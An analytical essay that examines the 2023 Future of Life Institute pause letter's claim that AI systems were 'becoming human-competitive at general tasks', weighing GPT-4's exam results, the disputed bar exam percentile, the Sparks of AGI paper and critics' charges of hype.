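# The 2023 AI pause letter's claim that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks"

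## What the letter said and what the sentence can mean

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No pause followed, but one of the letter's premises is still relevant, the claim that contemporary AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". This sentence is loose enough to mean quite different things, so whether it was right depends first on how it is read, and then on the evidence FLI had in March 2023 and what AI systems have done since.

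The letter's yardstick was GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI had released on 14 March 2023. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It can then answer questions, write and program, because the text that follows a clear question is likely to be an answer.

### The letter and its signatures

FLI dates the letter 22 March 2023, but most people heard of it on 29 March, when Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it for Fortune. FLI had put the text under embargo, but it got onto social media too soon and some people maliciously added false names, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March, and FLI's own copy of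 5 May shows 27,565. A year on, FLI's executive director put the figure above 30,000 (Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*).

FLI staff drafted the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories learned of it when FLI asked them to sign, and FLI acknowledged that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. The signatures are therefore decent evidence that people wanted to slow AI development, but weak evidence that thousands of them had considered the sentence about human-competitiveness and found it true.

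The proposed pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so laboratories could go on refining and selling what they already had. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. Kahn noticed that the letter does not define "powerful". FLI answered in the FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy.

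### Two sentences that look alike

The claim opens the letter's second paragraph and leads straight into four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The claim makes these questions urgent, because none would be very pressing if AI were nowhere near human performance. But they assume different levels of ability. A machine needs only to write passable short texts to flood information channels with propaganda, while automating all the jobs requires a machine that can do every one of them.

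The claim is easy to confuse with the letter's first sentence, which is a warning that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. That sentence is about a kind of system and could be true even if nobody had built one, while the claim is about systems that existed in March 2023.

In footnote 1, attached to the letter's opening sentence, FLI listed twelve works on the risks of AI. The first alphabetically, Bender, Gebru and colleagues' 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", described a language model as a system that joins word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. In footnote 3, attached to the claim, FLI cited two works, both only days old. They were OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the "Sparks" paper, in which Microsoft researchers argued that an early version of GPT-4 was a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI),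 a disputed term for AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task.

FLI did not cite the Stochastic Parrots paper as proof that GPT-4 rivals people, though anyone who merges the sentences will think it did. A separate and fair complaint is that the paper didn't belong in footnote 1, since Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* pointed out that none of the paper's concerns centred on "too powerful AI". Some of the criticism also addresses a different sentence than people assume. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the paper's authors, in their reply to the letter, quoted the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which comes from the opening sentence.

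Footnote 3 has one more oddity. Both works in it are about GPT-4, so the plural "contemporary AI systems" rests on a single model.

### What the words leave open

"Becoming" describes a trend, so supporting the claim requires scores from at least two systems of different dates, on the same test and compared with the same people. The word also makes the claim hard to refute, because a system can keep becoming competitive for years without getting there. FLI didn't say how far the systems were from human level or how fast they were approaching it. A reasonable, testable reading is that the newest systems had reached human level at some of the tasks in question and were gaining on the rest.

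"Human-competitive" has an older and quite exact meaning in genetic programming, a technique that breeds computer programs by mutation, recombination and selection. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) calls a result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria. For example, it might qualify for a patent, equal a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new, or hold its own in a regulated contest against human players or human-written programs. Koza counted 76 such results, and the standard was not always high. One was a soccer-playing program that finished mid-table among 34 human-written rivals at the 1998 RoboCup. The organisers of the Humies, an annual prize for such results, replaced the eight criteria with four in 2026, and a program must now win its contest (*Human-Competitive Awards 2004*).

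Nothing in the letter suggests that FLI was using Koza's definition of "human-competitive". Under that definition, the claim would not have been new, since Koza's examples go back to 1994. FLI's claim was new because it was about "general tasks", while Koza's term applies to one result in one field.

Because the letter doesn't define "human-competitive", it also leaves open which people the machine has to match. A machine might know more contract law than a passer-by but less than a contract lawyer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and giving both the same tasks, instructions and tools. That is a sensible way to measure ordinary competence, but it won't show whether a firm could do without its accountants. Researchers often don't compare machines with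 people at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews papers that introduce benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI systems) for language models, and found that 146 of the papers presented a human baseline and 305 did not.

"Competitive" also has a market sense, in which a system can compete with a worker by being somewhat worse but much cheaper. FLI's question about jobs suggests this sense, and a test score alone can't show whether a system is competitive in this way.

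"General tasks" is the oddest phrase in the claim, because "general" describes abilities, not tasks. FLI presumably meant either many kinds of task or nearly all of them. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, draws almost the same distinction when she discusses whether a system must do *something* that only people could do before, or *anything* people can do, to earn the label "AI" (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

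The claim has a narrow reading and a broad one. The narrow reading is that AI matches ordinary or trained people at many separate, well-defined tasks. The broad reading is that it matches people at most of the work they do, including long and open-ended tasks.

The narrow and broad readings need different evidence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. The narrow reading requires only a short inference from test to claim. It needs a good spread of tasks, a known group of people who did them under the same conditions, and some assurance that the questions were not in the model's training data. Failures at other tasks don't count against it. For the broad reading, the tasks have to come from the work people do rather than from existing tests, and they have to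 last as long as they do in that work. Failures count heavily against this reading because "most of the work" is a claim about proportions.

If a model passes a bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice, with a better score than most human candidates, that is one good piece of evidence for the claim on the narrow reading. Similar results in medicine, programming and translation would add to it. To represent a client, the same model would have to find out what happened, including what the client would rather leave out, look up the law of the right jurisdiction, meet the filing deadlines, bargain with the other side, and change course when an unexpected document turns up. The exam covers very little of this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor remarked in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that it isn't a lawyer's job "to answer bar exam questions all day". *Re-Evaluating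 GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* adds that the exam GPT-4 took does not test the legal doctrine of any particular American jurisdiction.

Long tasks are also harder because errors accumulate. If a case takes 50 steps and the model independently gets each one right 98% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Human lawyers make mistakes too, but they manage by noticing and fixing them. The broad reading therefore depends a good deal on whether the model can do the same, which a test of short, separate questions barely measures. A model that passed the exam and then mishandled the case would be evidence for the narrow reading and against the broad one.

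### Can a test show "general" ability at all?

Some critics think evidence of this sort could never show that a model is "general", however many tests it passes. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made this case using a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are arbitrary, with one devoted to carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

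Raji and colleagues' argument is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Benchmarks in speech recognition and machine translation began in the 1980s with narrow tasks that could be checked against the practical job. Later benchmarks were labeled "general", and Raji and colleagues looked at how their makers had chosen the contents. The makers of GLUE, a well-known test of "general language understanding", gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then cut these to eight or nine, partly because of problems such as licensing and awkward file formats. The result is a convenience sample, so a high score shows only that a model does well on those tasks. On their view, adding more tasks doesn't fix this. Companies have drawn large conclusions from such scores. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft called one model's better-than-human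 score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

This objection is a serious problem for the broad reading but much less so for the narrow one, which needs only the kind of benchmarks that Raji and colleagues accept, those for concrete, well-scoped tasks. They also wrote before GPT-4, and they explicitly set AGI aside to discuss claims about single abilities such as vision or language. Bender has since drawn the link to AGI in a talk, according to *AI off the Rails*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. The objection also concerns proof, since a system could be broadly capable even if no fixed set of questions could establish it. We would then have to look at how well it does real work.

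Bender's 2026 article criticizes the term "AI systems", the subject of FLI's sentence. The term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match faces and generate text. A single system that did all of this would look like a flexible learner, but Bender argues that these are separate systems, each with its own purpose. The plural in FLI's claim allows the same confusion, because a chess engine, a translation program and a protein predictor are together "human-competitive" at several tasks even though none of them is general.

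The reply is that GPT-4 was one system. In March 2023, Kahn described models of its type as able to do many different tasks, such as coding, drafting legal documents and analysing data, without specific training. To switch tasks, the user types a different request to the same model. Bender distinguishes three things that researchers mean by generalisation: a system works on data it has not seen before, one type of algorithm can be trained separately for different tasks, or a machine learns as flexibly as a person. A large language model falls between the second and the third, because a single trained model does the various tasks but need not learn as flexibly as a person.

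Bender grants that such models produce plausible text in many domains, and thinks this is why people are fooled. In her view, the models manipulate only the form of language, and readers imagine the mind behind it. She may be right about understanding. But the narrow reading requires only that the contract or code be as good as a person's, whether or not the model understands it, and one can check that case by case. The argument about lumping systems together is much weaker against this letter, because its footnote refers to a single model.

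The museum argument also has a reply. In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Johnson, summarising the commentary for the University of California, describes them as relying on a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence rather than one decisive test, as people do when judging one another's intelligence.

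Exam results are difficult to compare between AI systems and people. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can pass the bar can almost certainly also keep a diary and follow up a phone call. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that language models solve problems differently from people, so the same score is much weaker evidence of abilities the exam didn't test.

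## What the GPT-4 exam scores showed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one of the two works FLI cited for the claim, compares GPT-4 with people mainly through exams. The results table has 34 entries, from the bar exam to a theory test for sommeliers, and OpenAI reported "human-level performance" on most of them. But OpenAI wrote in the abstract that GPT-4 is "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". FLI left this qualification out of the letter. It bears directly on the difference between the narrow and broad readings of the claim, though a short letter can't repeat every caveat in its sources.

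### How OpenAI tested the model

OpenAI used recent official exam papers, or practice papers from study guides, and did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt included solved examples, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. The researchers usually tested their method on one version of an exam, then ran another version once for the score. GPT-4 had a single attempt at each written question. Where the quality of the writing counted, contractors experienced in marking such essays graded the answers. OpenAI graded the rest against official rubrics.

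The researchers then combined the marks using the best public approximation of each exam's scoring rules, and compared the total with the distribution of human scores to get a percentile, the share of candidates who scored lower. When many candidates share a mark, the percentile is a range. For example, GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 in Advanced Placement (AP) Biology, a college-level exam for American high-school students. About 15% of candidates get a 5, so the range is 85th to 100th. OpenAI plotted the lower end.

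A high score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. To check for this, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for them. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three appeared. OpenAI then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

The share of contaminated questions ranged from none in the bar exam to 39% in the LSAT (the law school admission test) and 92% in AP English Literature. In the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the others, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. It scored 163 with the contaminated questions and 169 without them, and OpenAI reported the lower score.

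This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing answers to questions it had seen word for word, but weaker evidence about near-copies, because the search can miss a question that differs slightly from the version in the training data. OpenAI also didn't check the smaller dataset used in the last stage of training, when human feedback shapes the model's answers, though it thought contamination there was unlikely.

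### Very good and very bad results

OpenAI gave a percentile for 26 of the 34 entries. In 20 of these, GPT-4 beat the median human candidate even at the lower end of its percentile range. Some of the other six results were very poor. A few entries from OpenAI's table show how wide the spread was. GPT-3.5 is the earlier model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
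|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 169 / 170 | ~99th | ~63rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | ~90th | ~10th |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th | below 5th |
| Leetcode, hard (programming problems) | 3 of 45 solved | none given | none given |

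GPT-4's scores were uneven in a way that would be very strange in a person. It got five of the 25 AMC 10 questions right, about what random guessing among five options would produce. Yet it got ten of 25 right on the AMC 12, the harder contest for older students, which put it between the 45th and 66th percentiles. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, and OpenAI had to estimate the percentiles for both contests from the previous year's results. In programming, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy Leetcode problems but only 21 of 80 medium ones. Its Codeforces rating is an average over ten contests, and in about half of the simulated runs it solved nothing, which counts as a rating of zero.

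"Human-level" performance in OpenAI's report means performance comparable to that of the people who took each exam, and these groups differ widely. Codeforces contestants can already program, so GPT-4's score below the 5th percentile there may still be better than most adults could manage. USA Biology Olympiad semifinalists are also a selected group, and GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile or above among them.

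The word "becoming" implies change over time, and the GPT-3.5 column allows that comparison. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the LSAT result rose from about the 40th percentile to the 88th, and the GRE quantitative result rose from the 25th to the 80th. Scores did not improve on GRE Writing, AP English Language or AP English Literature, and the AMC 10 score fell. FLI therefore had evidence of a trend, though it was uneven across exams.

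OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on standard AI benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. OpenAI compared these scores with other models' scores rather than people's, so the results support the claim that AI systems were improving but not that they were competitive with humans.

### Where the bar exam's 90th percentile came from

The bar exam result was probably the most widely publicised, and its percentile is the most doubtful. The Uniform Bar Exam lasts 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400. Half the points are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest are for six essays and two longer "performance tests", in which candidates produce a piece of legal writing from a file of documents. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273.

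OpenAI left the bar exam testing to outside collaborators, two of whom worked for the legal AI company Casetext. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested the model on official multiple-choice questions from past exams and the written questions from July 2022. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, against 68% for the average student and 49.2% for ChatGPT. It did best in contracts, with 88.1%, and scored below the average student in torts and constitutional law. Its total was 297 points in their paper and 298 in OpenAI's table, a clear pass in every state that uses the exam.

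You can't convert 298 into a percentile without knowing how other test-takers scored, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish this. OpenAI gave no source for the 90th percentile. Katz and colleagues had mentioned it only in a footnote to their draft, where they relied on a chart from a recent sitting. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified that sitting as the February 2019 Illinois exam.

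Eric Martínez, an MIT doctoral student in cognitive science with a law degree, showed in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* why February candidates are a bad comparison group. Most of them are retaking the exam after failing it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. The median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July, so a score of 298 beats about 90% of candidates in February but only about 68% in July.

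Even the July figure slightly overstates GPT-4's standing, because about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, but nobody publishes their full score distribution, so he estimated it. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same mean, which gives an estimated mean total of 287.6. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above that.

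How many people those 10.4 points overtake depends on how widely the scores spread, which the standard deviation measures. Martínez assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean and one other point are then enough to fix the whole curve, and a pass mark is such a point if the pass rate is known. The formula is

σ = (x − µ) / z

where σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, µ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the mean, which one can look up from the share of candidates who fail. Martínez used the pass mark and first-time pass rate of New York, the state with the most candidates.

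New York's pass mark on the bar exam is 266. If 26% of first-time takers fail and their scores follow a bell curve, the pass mark is 0.643 standard deviations below their mean of 287.6. One standard deviation is then (287.6 − 266) / 0.643, or about 33.6 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.31 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile, the same as Martínez's estimate.

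This method may be inaccurate because it combines a national mean with one state's pass rate, and New York's candidates may not be typical. The error is unlikely to matter much, though, because GPT-4's score is so close to the mean. A standard deviation of 28 would put GPT-4 at about the 64th percentile, and a standard deviation of 40 would put it at about the 60th.

Martínez also compared GPT-4 with people who passed, by removing all totals below 270, the most common pass mark. These are his estimates for each group:

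| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time candidates | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed | ~45th or ~48th | ~69th | ~15th |

The last row has two figures for the whole exam because Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his abstract and the 45th in his results. The higher figure is probably left over from an earlier version. An abstract of *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* dated May 2023 gives the 48th percentile overall and the 63rd among first-time test takers, and Martínez later changed how he calculated the standard deviation. The standard deviation of 33.6 from the example above gives about the 46th percentile, which is also closer to the lower figure.

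First-time takers are the fairest of these groups for testing the letter's claim, because they have legal training and haven't been selected for failing or passing. The last row compares GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, among whom it ranks slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom in writing.

### Doubts about the score itself

The analysis so far assumes that the score of 298 is accurate. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half 50 times and got 75.6% on average, almost exactly the original result. But the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when also given solved examples and detailed instructions. Among first-time test-takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

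GPT-4's score on the written half is less certain. Two of the original researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded it together and gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is usually a pass. Martínez pointed out that real bar examiners work from detailed guidelines for each question, receive training, and grade 30 practice essays blind beforehand to make sure they agree. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland. Nobody knows what marks those answers had received, so it's unclear what mark an equally good answer should get. The two graders also knew they were reading a machine's work.

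Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not replicate the official process, but replied that they had marked conservatively, that colleagues who read a sample of the answers gave marks at least as high, and that anyone can read GPT-4's answers online. This is a good defence of the pass but a much weaker one of the percentile. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the pass mark of 270, so the graders would have had to be wildly wrong for it to have deserved a fail, and Martínez agrees that they probably weren't. But if the written half deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on that half, and to about the 52nd on the whole exam.

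Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point resolves the objection about February. Throwing out high essay scores might make the 298 too low, but a group full of repeaters would still be an unfair comparison. The pandemic can't explain the gap either. Illinois stopped publishing these charts in 2019, so the July chart that gives the 68th percentile also predates the pandemic. Martínez is right on this point, and the 90th percentile was misleading.

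### From the exam to the job

Even a correct percentile would be weak evidence about legal work, partly because the exam is general and unlike a lawyer's job. People also take it without books, as Martínez points out, while GPT-4 has absorbed so much text in training that the exam is in effect open-book for it. A client may not care where the knowledge comes from, but lawyers can look things up at work, so GPT-4 would lose part of its exam advantage there.

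The performance tests are the best evidence against this scepticism. Candidates get a file of documents and a small library of law, often from an invented state, and have 90 minutes to write something like a memo. Everyone works from the same materials, and the task is one a junior lawyer might do. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle because it had to ignore the real law it had learned and use only the law in the file. It mostly managed this, and they gave it 4.2 out of 6. However, they made the test easier by giving the model one part of the task at a time. This meant that people had already decided how to break up the problem, which is a good part of a lawyer's work.

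GPT-4 also made errors that would matter to a client. It miscalculated who should get what from an invalid trust, and it got a question about a federal court's jurisdiction wrong. Law students make such mistakes too, as Katz and colleagues say, and few who pass write a faultless exam. But OpenAI warned that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and doesn't double-check its work when it is likely to make a mistake. The last stage of training had also made its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. This is a serious weakness in a long case, where errors accumulate. Katz and colleagues recommended keeping a person in the loop for the foreseeable future.

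The sommelier exams are a simpler example of the gap between exam scores and the ability to do a job. GPT-4 scored 77% on the theory exam for the advanced certificate, but it could not taste wine.

In March 2023, OpenAI's report supported the narrow reading fairly well. GPT-4 did better than the typical candidate in most of the exams with a human comparison, even with its bar exam score at the 62nd percentile instead of the 90th. Given the exceptions in contest mathematics, competitive programming and English, "many tasks" is more accurate than "nearly all". The report was poor evidence for the broad reading, since none of the exams resembled weeks of real work. FLI couldn't have known about Martínez's correction, which came out two months after the letter, but OpenAI's qualification was in the second sentence of the report's abstract.

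## The Sparks paper, the charge of hype and the replies

The other work in footnote 3, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, made a much bolder case than OpenAI's exam table. In this 155-page paper, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck argued that GPT-4 was a step toward AGI. A New York Times report on the paper, reprinted by the Khaleej Times, described AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Microsoft was the first large technology company to publish such a bold claim, but it was not a neutral party because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

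### What the Microsoft researchers did

The researchers worked with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and other unwanted output. They gave it many kinds of tasks over several months. One task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile is stable. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows, with space between them, and resting the laptop on top, where its flat surface would support the next layer.

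In another trial, GPT-4 drew a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which it did. The repair is more informative than the original drawing because a model might have learned code for a unicorn from its training data, but to fix the damaged version it has to identify what is missing and where it goes.

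The researchers also asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is ancient and appears in many textbooks, so GPT-4 didn't have to discover any mathematics. Bubeck was impressed that both the mathematics and the verse were good.

Bubeck and his colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and skills. Bubeck said it could do many, if not most, of the things he had thought it couldn't. Peter Lee, who leads research at Microsoft, said he was very sceptical at first, but that his scepticism turned into frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear".

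Examples like these show that GPT-4 could do something once, but not how often. If a model solves a certain kind of puzzle 30% of the time, someone who tries five such puzzles has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of seeing at least one success, and that success may look just as clever as one from a model that never fails. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, acknowledged that the behaviours "are not always consistent". To judge whether GPT-4 was human-competitive at such puzzles, one would need its success rate and people's on the same ones.

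### Objections to the paper

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has long criticised large language models, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" the day after it came out. Marcus thought the phrase "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI was so vague that it might describe a calculator. GPT-4 still made things up, was unreliable and, as the Microsoft researchers acknowledged, couldn't plan complex tasks. His more serious complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's design or training data. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or reproducing memorised material if you don't know what it was trained on.

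This complaint is weaker against the Sparks paper than against the exams. An odd puzzle about nine eggs and a nail is less likely to be in the training data than an old exam question, which is a decent reason to test a model informally. But outsiders couldn't use the early version. They could try the puzzle on the public GPT-4, but a failure would prove little because Microsoft said that version was less powerful. Marcus also passed on a warning from Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so even a new puzzle might soon end up there.

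Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the researchers admit in the introduction that their approach is subjective and informal and may not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. Bubeck and Lee rather strengthened Sap's case when they said they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. The researchers deserve credit for admitting the limits of their approach, but FLI did not mention the admission when it cited the paper.

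Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines, and that treating AI and humans as contestants in a "game show competition" is the wrong way to think about it. Her objection applies to FLI's word "human-competitive" as much as to Microsoft's "AGI". Still, an employer choosing between a human translator and a translation program has to compare them, however the program works.

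Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed how easily researchers can find "sparks" that aren't there. Their target was a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of FLI, rather than the Sparks paper. Gurnee and Tegmark had predicted the coordinates of places from a language model's internal activity, and took this as a sign that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues fed a small, untrained neural network noisy coordinates for 4,217 places along with 490 columns of random numbers, and could still recover a rough world map from its internal activity.

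They then took a language model trained to sort statements about the US Federal Reserve's policy into "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" (favouring low ones) and neutral. They fitted a formula that predicted inflation from the model's internal activity. But the formula also predicted higher inflation when they gave the model sentences about a growing number of hawks, meaning the birds, and lower inflation when the sentences were about a shrinking number of doves.

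These experiments examine the inside of a model, so they don't refute the egg and unicorn examples in the Sparks paper, but their lesson about method still applies. Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to assume that a model is only recombining material from its training data until it passes a test that such a model would probably fail. The Sparks researchers' surprise is not a test, though deleting the unicorn's horn was the beginning of one.

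### Was the claim badly sourced?

Critics made several separate charges against the letter, one of them about its sourcing. Bender attacked footnote 3 in a Twitter thread on the letter. The footnote was thin, since one of its two works came from OpenAI, which made GPT-4, and the other from Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner.

The charge is right about the Sparks paper but only partly right about OpenAI's report, because outsiders could give exams to the public GPT-4, as Martínez did. Of the two sources in footnote 3, OpenAI's report therefore supports the narrow reading fairly well, while the Sparks paper added little that anyone could check.

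"Stochastic Parrots" was cited in footnote 1, and its authors had a different complaint, that FLI had cited them in support of a letter they rejected. Tegmark told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." By this standard the citation was a mistake, because they publicly objected to the wording of the sentence that cited them.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI cited, also complained. She had argued that AI already poses serious risks, and she told Reuters that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make them worse. FLI also cited Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who stood by the letter.

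Tegmark's standard works much better for footnote 3. OpenAI reported human-level performance on most of the exams it used, and the Microsoft researchers made a stronger claim than the letter did.

### Did the letter exaggerate?

Gebru, Bender and two of their Stochastic Parrots co-authors answered FLI on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. Fox Business quoted the phrase in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

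They considered hype harmful as well as inaccurate. They argued that language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems" and makes them seem human deceives people into thinking there is a sentient being behind the text (quoted in Axbom, 2023). As a result, they said, people trust ChatGPT's answers too readily and hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor quoted the claim and objected that FLI had taken OpenAI's results at face value. They argued that tests designed for humans reveal little about a model's usefulness in the real world. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates what it criticises. In their view, this helps AI companies by making their tools seem otherworldly and giving them an excuse to keep their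 models locked down.

The critics were right that the claim is exaggerated on the broad reading, which the letter encourages by following the claim almost immediately with a question about automating away all the jobs. The charge of exaggeration is much weaker on the narrow reading, given GPT-4's exam results.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples offer some support for the claim that AI systems are human-competitive and some reason to doubt it. They expected AI tools to shift power from workers to companies, citing image generators built on artists' unpaid work. These generators can hurt artists' bargaining position only if customers accept generated images in place of some of the artists' work, which makes the tools competitive in the market sense. But the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Companies may use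 a tool for work it does badly, so wide use doesn't prove competence.

Bender stated in May 2026 that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. If so, later systems' high scores on hard tasks can't refute it alone, because it concerns how a model produces text, not how well it performs. Showing that the description is inaccurate would require evidence that the model uses meaning, and a test score is at best indirect evidence of that.

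This defence also means that the description can't be used as evidence against FLI's claim, because it doesn't predict low scores. The charge that FLI inflated the systems' capabilities, however, is empirical, and GPT-4's results bear on it directly. Results from much later systems are mostly evidence about whether FLI's claim has since become true.

### Present harms

The critics also accused FLI of drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Gebru and colleagues listed the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for their products' outputs. Bender's list in VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for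 AI pause shines light on fierce debate* also includes environmental damage from heavy energy use.

Narayanan and Kapoor compared FLI's worries with problems that already existed. They were less worried about the floods of propaganda FLI warned of than about ordinary users trusting a chatbot's wrong answer. In response to the fear that all jobs would be lost, they pointed to workers paid less than $2 an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT. They also thought losing control of civilisation was a less pressing concern than chatbots leaking confidential details, which users had already got nearly every released chatbot to do.

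The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in its FAQs that it was "absolutely not" unconcerned about present harms, among which it named discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of power. It also mentioned its support for the EU's AI Act. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that FLI didn't care, but it doesn't address whether the letter drew attention away from those harms, which neither side measured. The criticism fits many of the signatories poorly, though. Bengio, for example, wrote that damage to people alive today "should not be put aside".

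The charge of distraction also has no bearing on whether the claim was right, because a true claim can distract people as easily as a false one.

### How FLI reworded the claim

One question in the FAQs was whether the letter just fuelled AI hype. FLI answered that current systems were "becoming quite general" and were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". That wording is better than the letter's. "General" describes the systems instead of the tasks, and "becoming" applies only to their generality. FLI was more definite about timing, since it called the systems "already" human-competitive, but it claimed less about scope, because a wide variety of tasks need not include most of the work people do.

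The new wording is close to the narrow reading. OpenAI's results fit it reasonably well, although "very wide" is generous for evidence that was largely exam results.

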